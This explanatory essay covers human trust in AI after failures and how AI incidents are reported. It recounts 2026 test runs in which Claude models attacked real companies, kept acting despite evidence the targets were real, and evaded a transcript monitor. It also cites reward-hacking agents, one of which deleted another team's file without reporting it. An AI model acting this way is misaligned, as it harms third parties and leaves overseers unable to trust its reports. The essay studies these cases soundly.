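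Ayaz and colleagues propose that expressive cures make a mistake seem like a social violation instead of a malfunction. That would connect this work to the cheating robots, which people also stopped treating as merely faulty. But the brain data are only indirect evidence, because an awkward conversation takes more effort to follow regardless of what people think the other party intends. The mistakes also combined bad manners, such as interrupting, with illogical advice, so it is unclear which people were reacting to. All 50 participants were young men, and they met only one robot design. The link between oxytocin and distrust is a correlation, and further checks supported it only weakly.

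Good manners alone may not help much either. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* looked at robots without a humanlike form and found that trust was lowest when they behaved incorrectly.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

After a mistake, a machine can also try to win back trust by talking about it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) scripts several responses for a robot that has taken a delivery to the wrong room:

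| Response | What the robot tells the user |
|---|---|
| Short explanation | It mixed up the room numbers |
| Long explanation | A smudge on its cameras confused it, and a staff member has cleaned the lens |
| Apology with a promise | It is sorry and will make sure this doesn't happen again |
| Denial | It made no mistake, and the problem was the room information it received |

The evidence on which response works best is mixed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports in its review that apologies in which the robot takes the blame work better than denials, and that a denial can do worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst. The denial in the table also blames something outside the robot. The results may differ because a robot that explains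 a failure accepts that something went wrong, while a robot that denies it asks the user to doubt what they have just seen.

Even a successful apology usually restores only part of the trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a construction robot apologized with a sad face after failing to deliver materials. The paper measures recovery as a share of what the failure cost:

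share recovered = (trust after apology − trust after failure) ÷ (trust before failure − trust after failure)

Trust in the robot was 65.3 before people worked with it and rose to 76.5 after an early success. It then fell to about 57 after the failure, a figure implied by the reported recovery of 44 percent, and returned to 65.6 after the robot apologized. Whether that counts as a good repair depends on the starting point, since the apology recovered less than half of the loss but brought trust back to its initial level. After a failure in a second task, an apology recovered 38 percent of the loss, and trust ended at 61.0, a little below where it had begun. Some of the recovery might have happened without an apology, as the surprise wore off.

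Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Esterwood worries that people may never give a robot that has improved the chance to show it.

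However, the participants' stubbornness seems reasonable. An apology is evidence that the next delivery will go well only if a robot that has fixed its fault is more likely to apologize than one that has not. If the designers programmed every robot to apologize after every error, the apology has a diagnosticity of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the robot's ability. A promise is riskier because the next failure breaks it. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. The long explanation in the table is more useful to a skeptical user, who can check the lens.

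Addressing a failure early seems to help repair trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. They trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes than if it did nothing to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust after its violation than during it. This result is valuable because the study measured what people did.

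Many other studies of repair measure outcomes less closely tied to use, such as which apology people prefer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared chatbot apologies and generally preferred those that explained the error, though they had trouble agreeing on the right apology for a hallucination, where a chatbot makes something up. People can like an apology and still check every later answer. The study also had no condition without an apology, so it can't show whether any apology was better than none.

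A machine can also regain some trust simply by behaving well again. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 people read logs of an AI agent's work over a simulated week. In one sequence, the agent first stepped in as much as the user wanted, then misjudged how much to step in, then got it right again. Readers rated its final action as highly appropriate (4.71), but their trust, which started at 4.43, recovered only to 3.43. One participant saw no major harm but lost trust because the agent "handled things differently from what was requested".

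People can return to using a system without regaining their trust in it. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people would use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to adjust the forecasts lets people act on their doubts without abandoning the algorithm, though it doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

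### Delegating to an agent again

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, can fail in more ways than a forecaster can. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from online forums about AI and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure. They left out cases where an agent simply wasn't capable of the task and focused on its conduct, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work it had not done.

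Seventy-three experienced users then each read about five kinds of failure. For each one, they said whether it had happened to them and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how willing they would be to delegate again. They were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, with an average rating of 2.14, about 0.9 points below the other failures. Only 17 people rated this failure, so the exact figure is uncertain. Users considered it much less serious when an agent asked for permission it didn't need or stopped too early.

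People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who had not but thought one could happen. They also rated the failure 0.60 points less serious. Mittal and colleagues compare this with gambling research, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

They also found that people who had experienced the failure tended to propose practical remedies, such as clearer instructions or more checking, while people who only imagined it more often thought of restricting what the agent is allowed to do. One user threw away an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work by hand and now reviews every change before accepting it. This user rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

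The sample may exaggerate the benefit of experience. Participants had to be using agents already, and most used them very often, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit after a serious failure. The failures that participants had experienced may also have been mild. A fairer test would randomly assign people either to experience a staged failure or to read a description of it, then compare how often each group gave the agent another task.

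### Failures people only read about

Most people learn about serious AI failures from the news. They don't see the many times the system worked, and they have no chance to find a way around the problem. If the pattern in Mittal's survey holds more widely, a news story should put people off more than experiencing the same failure would. In Longoni and colleagues' studies of government benefits, readers reported being more reluctant to apply for a service run by an algorithm, but they were only imagining that they needed it.

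None of the experiments above followed the actual use of a product before and after a widely reported failure. Companies and analytics firms count several things that could help, but each has a flaw as a measure of public reaction:

- Visits to a website include people who come because of the news, so a scandal could raise them.
- Downloads mostly count new users and can stay level while existing users leave.
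- Ridership of self-driving taxis depends on how many cars are running. If the company or a regulator takes them off the road after a crash, ridership falls whatever passengers think.

Any of these figures also needs a comparison, because use changes for other reasons too. The obvious choice is a similar product that was not in the news. Its change in visits can be subtracted from the change for the product that failed.

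Suppose a chatbot's weekly visits fall from 100 million to 90 million after a failure makes headlines, while a rival's rise from 100 million to 105 million. Subtracting the rival's change from the first chatbot's gives an estimated loss of 15 million visits. But if both would otherwise have stayed at 100 million, and the rival's extra visits came from people leaving the first chatbot, the real loss is only 10 million. If the story instead put people off both chatbots, and both would otherwise have reached 110 million, the first chatbot's real loss is 20 million. This last possibility is a serious one because people generalize from one AI system to others.

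Comparing places would avoid some of this, for example if a failure was big news in one country and hardly reported in another. Records that follow the same people over time would be better still, because totals don't show what people use a system for. Someone might stop asking a chatbot about their medication and ask for more recipes instead, and the number of visits would not change.

Growing use can also hide a reaction to failures. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which the share of interactions where users handed a whole task to its coding agent rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent that August. During the same months, people in the forums were complaining about agents. Use can therefore grow while people complain, but we can't tell from these figures how much faster it would have grown if the agents had failed less often.

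### Why people keep using systems they distrust

One of the forum users Mittal and colleagues quote complained of having to "babysit" an agent so closely that doing the work alone would be quicker. Most people would presumably stop at that point, but they can lose a lot of confidence before they reach it. Suppose that a programming job takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes ten minutes and checking the result takes 15, and if the result is bad, the user throws it away and does the job by hand:

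expected minutes = 10 + 15 + 60 × chance of failure

If the user expects the agent to fail 10 percent of the time, the job takes 31 minutes on average. If a week of frequent failures raises that estimate to 50 percent, the average rises to 55 minutes. A survey would record a collapse in the user's confidence, but using the agent would still save five minutes. The agent stops being worth using only when the chance of failure passes 58 percent.

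This depends on the user catching every failure. Suppose one failure in ten goes unnoticed and takes ten hours to fix later. The expected time becomes 25 + 54 × chance of failure + 60 × chance of failure minutes, and the agent is worth using only if it fails less than about 31 percent of the time. The user who now expects it to fail half the time should stop using it. In Mittal's survey, people expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice, so they may have the least warning in the cases where distrust ought to change their behavior.

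In the first forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people had to stake all ten forecasts on either the model or the human, with no option to use the model and check its answers. People who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in both, yet most bet on the human. When two options are that close, a small loss of confidence can reverse the choice. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, where people could show their doubts by offering less, more errors lowered bids by only a few cents.

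People may also use a machine more or less because the alternative to it has changed, even if their opinion of the machine stays the same. In one of the forecasting studies, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. These people were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves and bet on the model less often. The reverse presumably happens at work, where an employee who has no time to do a job themselves before a deadline may use a program they trust no more than before.

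What people say about trusting a system and whether they use it may also reflect different judgments. Trustworthiness includes ability, benevolence and integrity, and the partner that took the risky route regained its reputation only for ability. Someone who thinks an AI system would put speed before their safety can reasonably say they don't trust it and still use it to check their spelling.

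## What an incident disclosure tells people about the machine

People who learn about an AI failure from the news depend on a description that often comes from the company whose system failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's case is especially useful because the company published an explanation in July and withdrew part of it in September, after checking it against the evidence.

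### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations.

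The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran it. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

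In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail. Seven runs and four models were now involved:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, then used login details that leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.
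- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after identifying the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error, and it later entered a third party's system.

### What each wording implies

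Headlines about the July disclosure used different verbs. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) used "hacked." Fox Business's *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) used the milder "accessed." *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) used "escaped," which implies that the models left a place where they were supposed to stay.

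The table lists what a reader could reasonably infer from each wording. Its entries are inferences from the path model of blame, not survey results.

| Wording | Agency of the model | Intent | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It "hacked" companies | High, since hacking takes skill | It meant to attack those companies | Not mentioned |
| It "escaped" testing | High, since it found a way out | It wanted to get out | The testers failed to contain it |
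| It "accessed" systems | Unclear | Possibly none | Not mentioned |
| It "believed" it was in a simulation | Enough to form a view of its situation | It meant to attack, but not to harm anyone real | Whoever misinformed it |
| An "operational failure" | None needed | None | The company and its test partner |
| "Recklessness" | Enough to weigh a risk | It accepted a risk of harm without seeking harm | Whoever trained and tested it |

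"Hacked" is accurate about what Claude did, but the word alone doesn't tell readers that the testers had asked Claude to hack something. "Escaped" is more misleading, because the connection was already open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* likewise states that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". "Escaped" fits OpenAI's models better, since they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment.

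TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue", which suggests they had abandoned their assignment. But Anthropic found that they never stopped trying to solve the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 even tried to give up eight times.

Some coverage also blamed the organizations that Claude attacked. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test*, goes on to mention the "unwitting targets' lax cybersecurity practices". Claude did exploit basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. But readers could conclude that the victims were more at fault than the testers, just as the mock jurors moved an AI's share of the blame to its victim.

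### From "believed" to "reckless"

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want). It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. News outlets repeated the claim. For example, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) states in a caption that the models "believed they were operating inside simulated environments".

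This account made Claude seem rather like the pharmacist with the mislabeled bottle, so the blame moves to whoever misinformed it.

By September, Anthropic regretted drawing such firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from the model's statements alone. The July account had relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. In the Mythos 5 run, that text repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

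Anthropic then tested the explanation. In one test, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions.

Second, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious software, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model noted that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. It gave up its original route only when a line of text stated that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 percent of replays.

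If a false belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have stopped it more often. Anthropic therefore replaced the July explanation with two faults: "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing its task even though this could do harm.

"Reckless" still covers quite different behavior. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Further evidence that the business was real made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and those actions were mostly reading data. An explicit note from the operator stopped the actions completely. Opus 4.7 therefore responded to information about permission, but it hardly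 ever checked whether it had permission.

Anthropic found that Claude did not attempt concealment, meaning that it never tried to hide evidence of its actions. But when investigators paused the Mythos 5 run and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers if they described the exchange as private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect small, but it is a reason not to assume that the model's answers were fully candid.

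The July account was also too favorable to the research model. Anthropic had found it somewhat encouraging that its newest model stopped by itself. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. A single run can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Even an automated monitor apparently accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real. Anthropic tested the monitor, which is itself based on a Claude model and reviews transcripts for dangerous behavior. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought and about half when it could not.

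The word "reckless" directs attention to the model, but the September assessment also describes a human decision that may have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was given some impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably made the model less well aligned.

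### Should a disclosure use mental language?

Critics of words like "decided" and "believed" worry that such language lets those responsible for an AI system escape blame. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside, Rehak writes, so calling them agents "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that build, buy and use them. On this view, a sentence about a break-in should have the company that ran the test as its subject.

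In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute review research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They don't rule out scheming, but they object to researchers describing models as knowing, wanting and pretending on evidence that has simpler explanations.

One example is a well-known story about OpenAI's GPT-4, which supposedly tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. Another example is a study of models that cheat at chess. Its definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could simply be a bad one.

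Summerfield and colleagues compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers celebrated a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not estimate how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted another chimpanzee's signs, he found that its trainers had been prompting it without realizing it.

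The opposing argument is that people can't choose the right remedy unless they know why a model did something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts that a model's bad action alone does not prove bad intent. But if the model was deliberately getting around its restrictions, it will get around a simple text filter too, and its developers will need stronger and more expensive protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also wants investigators to ask about underlying "motives", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

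A purely mechanical description of the Mythos 5 incident, such as "a configuration error let traffic from a test environment reach the internet", would be true but would suggest that closing the connection solves the problem. Readers would not learn that the model tried one email provider after another, looked for money to pay for a phone number and changed its approach when that failed. They also would not expect it to respond to a block by trying a similar action, as Anthropic often saw it do in a small number of replays with a safety filter switched on.

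Rehak is right that people set the goal, since the testers asked Claude to break into something. But nobody told it to attack those organizations, and readers most need to understand that. We can call behavior goal-directed without claiming anything about consciousness. "The model kept looking for the flag after seeing signs that its target was real" describes what happened, and anyone with the transcript can check it.

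Anthropic's replays suggest a way to decide which descriptions of a model's mental state are justified. If Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, a notice denying permission should have changed its behavior, and the notice did. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have changed its behavior, but for the most part it didn't. The replays therefore give some support to "assumed it had permission" and much less to "believed it was in a simulation." A company that hasn't run such tests can report what the model wrote without claiming to know what it believed.

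Attributing a decision to an AI may also not always protect the company. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, the AI chose to commit the crime, but readers put even more blame on a developer who had not tested it properly. That story described what the developer had failed to do, so leaving the company out of the account may protect it more than any verb applied to the model.

### What experiments on wording have found

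A recent experiment found that describing AI in mental terms had little effect on how people perceived it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 815 Americans who read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read human-like wording, such as that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

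Before and after reading, participants answered questions on 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace workers. They also read short stories about AI failures, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for the failure.

The researchers used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings. It was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers.

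Part of this experiment is directly relevant to Rehak's argument. The human-like text about recommendation systems described the systems as influencing what people buy and watch, while the other version described companies using the systems to influence people. Yet naming companies as the actors made little or no difference to how much responsibility readers assigned to developers for AI failures.

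Another 97 of the participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's content than to its style. That seems right for opinions of AI's effect on society, but the change in views on safety testing is less certain, because the questions before and after reading were different and nobody in this group read a neutral text for comparison. Even the alarming articles barely changed how responsible people thought users and developers were.

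*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024), an earlier study of product descriptions, also found that human-like wording made its 954 participants no more likely overall to trust invented AI systems. The type of product, together with the kind of human-like wording, seemed to matter more.

Neither experiment varied how a failure was described. Swiderska and Küster did, and found that describing a robot's internal states did not reliably change how much of a mind readers saw in it. Calling a math assistant a "black box" did make people less likely to give it problems of any kind, but that version also removed a human-like name, logo and typing effect.

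Changing the facts of a story has had much clearer effects than changing its wording. In the bank-hacking stories, people blamed the AI far more when it chose to hack than when it followed an order. This suggests that a company should worry more about which facts it includes than about replacing every "decided" with "output". However, choosing between "hacked" and "accessed" may work differently from the wording changes in these experiments, because the two words can lead readers to imagine different events.

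Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same report of a break-in with either verb, and with or without a sentence about the open connection. If the sentence changes judgments of intent and the verb does not, the main problem with the headlines is the missing facts. If the verb changes those judgments only when the sentence is missing, readers are using the verb to guess at facts they don't have.

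### What companies must report by law

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under one of them, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later.

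The other duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, who report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not require authorities to publish either group's reports.

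Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

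The Claude incidents probably fall outside the California definition, which covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. So the public learned the details because Anthropic chose to publish them, and the company could decide how to describe them.

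### What a disclosure should contain

Investigators need more detail than ordinary readers do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that current reporting relies too heavily on public information, which leaves out useful but sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and interview staff. Most readers will never open a transcript, but a few facts could correct the main misunderstandings that headlines tend to create.

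The table marks which of these facts have support from experiments with readers and which are inferred from related findings or from the incidents themselves.

| What to disclose | In the Claude incidents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What the system was told | It was in a simulation with no internet access, and no system was off limits | Inferred: readers blamed a robot more when it knew about a harm, but that study did not vary its instructions |
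| Who set the goal and who chose the method | Testers asked for a break-in, and the models chose the real targets | Tested: choosing the method raised blame for the AI and lowered it for the user |
| How often it happens, and in how many runs | Six of 141,006 runs in the first search, but most runs in one later simulation | Inferred for harmful acts; tested for ordinary errors, where more failures lowered what people would pay |
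| Which other systems share the cause | The same partner built all four tests, and newer models sometimes behave similarly | Partly tested: learning that systems differ reduced doubts about them, but the effect of a shared cause is inferred |
| What the company changed | New monitoring, new tests and stricter rules for test partners | Inferred: adding human checks reduced doubts about a benefits algorithm, but no break-in was involved |

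The second item should cover the method as well as the goal, because the choice of method shifted blame in Carro and Lagnado's stories. For example, "We asked the model to break into a practice machine, and it attacked a real company instead" covers both.

Frequency is the easiest item to report misleadingly. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, may understate the risk, because most of those runs may never have offered a similar opportunity and the search missed some runs that had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. In a later simulation, Anthropic gave models an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

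That second figure can mislead in the other direction, because an automated program was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often ordinary users give a model an impossible task. Both figures, six in 141,006 runs and 82 percent of runs, describe the same company's models, and either one alone would give readers the wrong idea. A disclosure should therefore state the conditions along with the rate, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend for research on scheming.

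The incident had two causes, and each affects a different range of systems. The open connection affected tests in one partner's environment, so it has no bearing on a chatbot that someone uses for recipes. The model's behavior extends further, since Anthropic found milder biased reasoning in several models during training. Anthropic does not expect behavior this serious in ordinary use, where people aren't asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

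This kind of incident can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access. A reader who knew only about the configuration error could not explain that case.

For the last item, evidence that the changes work is more informative than a list of them. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, and that the older transcript monitor would have missed Mythos 5. The result for the older monitor helps readers judge the claim about the new ones, because it shows that the company tested its safeguards against the actual incident and published a failure.

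## How well people judge AI risk from one failure

Readers who get a fair account of an AI failure still have to decide what to expect from AI afterward. They may wonder whether this system will fail again, whether other systems share the fault, and whether the failure makes severe harm more likely. The same incident can be strong evidence on one of these questions and almost useless on another.

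| Question | What an accurate answer would be | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Will this system fail again? | A failure rate for one version of the system on a stated kind of task | Run it many more times and count |
| Do other systems share the fault? | A failure rate for each of them on the same task | Give them the same test |
| Does the failure bear on severe future harm? | A change in the probability of a particular harm by a particular date | Wait for the date, or examine each step of the argument |

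None of these answers settles whether the machine has a mind. A calculator with a badly designed chip will get the same sum wrong every time, and so will every other calculator with that chip, but nobody would conclude that the calculators want anything. A person, who does have a mind, may make a mistake once and never repeat it.

### One cheat in one run

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of AI models in December 2026. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent games a task instead of doing it properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

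The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
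|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Suppose someone knows that an agent runs on either GPT-6.2 Astra or Grok 4.7 and thinks the two equally likely. They watch one randomly chosen run from the test, and the agent cheats. The diagnosticity of that cheat is the ratio of the two rates:

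50.9% ÷ 0.8% ≈ 64

Grok is about 64 times as likely as Astra to cheat, so after seeing the cheat, the observer should be about 98 percent sure that the agent runs on Grok. An honest run would have been much weaker evidence, favoring Astra by only about 2 to 1, because Grok is honest in 49.1 percent of runs and Astra in 99.2 percent.

Now suppose the observer sees no runs and learns only that the agent cheated at least once in 1,000 independent runs. The probability of that is:

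1 − (1 − cheating rate)^(number of runs)

For Astra, this gives 1 − 0.992^1000, or 99.97 percent. For Grok, it is practically 100 percent. Both models would almost certainly cheat at least once, so learning that one of them did gives the observer no reason to favor either. The table shows how quickly the evidence fades as the number of runs grows:

| Runs | Astra cheats at least once | Grok cheats at least once | Ratio |
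|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 50.9% | 64 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 99.9% | 13 |
| 100 | 55% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 100% | 1.0 |

A count would solve the problem, because Astra should cheat about 8 times in 1,000 runs and Grok about 509 times.

### Failures that reach the news

A news story about an AI failure usually resembles the report about 1,000 runs more than the single run. People may use a popular system millions of times a day, and journalists write about the time it deleted someone's files. It would be more useful for readers to ask how likely they would be to see such a story even if the system were good, but they tend to ask how likely a good system would be to fail that way.

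The headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) is accurate and sounds damning. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks, and all five broke the rules. But the institute ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). If each model cheated in only 0.8 percent of runs, and the runs were independent, each would have a 98 percent chance of cheating at least once, and there would be about an 89 percent chance that all five did.

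The headline would probably have been the same if every model had cheated as rarely as Astra does in Gray Swan's tests, though that doesn't mean they did. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, and it used an automated monitor to find such runs. It warns that the monitor may have missed some, so its estimates are lower bounds. To compare the models, a reader would need those estimates rather than the fact that each model cheated at least once.

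Counting news stories doesn't help much either, because popular systems have more chances to fail. If people ran Grok 1,000 times and Astra a million times on tasks like Gray Swan's, Grok would cheat about 500 times and Astra about 8,000 times. Someone who judged by the number of complaints would wrongly think Astra much worse. The same problem affects Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. It helps identify kinds of failure, but it can't give a failure rate, because users don't report the runs that go well.

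However, a single report can disprove the belief that something never happens. Anyone who thought an AI model could not break into a real company's computers should have changed their mind after the security-test incidents of 2026, no matter how many runs had been uneventful. The reports were much weaker evidence about how often such break-ins happen.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which isn't always true. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and found that agents copy each other's cheats. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Suppose 1,000 runs come from ten teams of 100 agents, and every agent copies the first member of its team. The 1,000 runs then amount to ten independent ones, and a report of at least one cheat favors Grok over Astra by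 13 to 1. Such a report is more informative when the runs influence one another, but a reader would rarely know that they did.

### Whether the same fault will come back

An average failure rate can poorly predict how often a particular user will see failures. Astra's 0.8 percent rate could come from cheating occasionally in many scenarios, or from cheating in one of every five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, someone whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating often, while other users would rarely, if ever, see it.

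AI models' errors in mathematics cluster around particular numbers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on word problems while varying the numbers. One older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, repeatedly failed at 35 × 43 in one problem, and another repeatedly failed at a simple multiplication when the problem included the fraction 2/7. A user who sees such an error should expect it again on the same problem but can infer much less about problems with other numbers.

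Asking again is therefore not a reliable check. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined how consistently agents behaved when they repeated a task. On hard tasks, it found 61 cases in which a model took much the same steps each time, and in 52 of them the model was consistently wrong. Part of this result follows from the paper's definition of a hard task as one that models usually fail. Still, getting the same answer three times on a difficult question doesn't prove that the answer is right.

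The rate also depends on the conditions. In the UK institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions online in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work, it found only four incidents as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed, or about one in 120 million.

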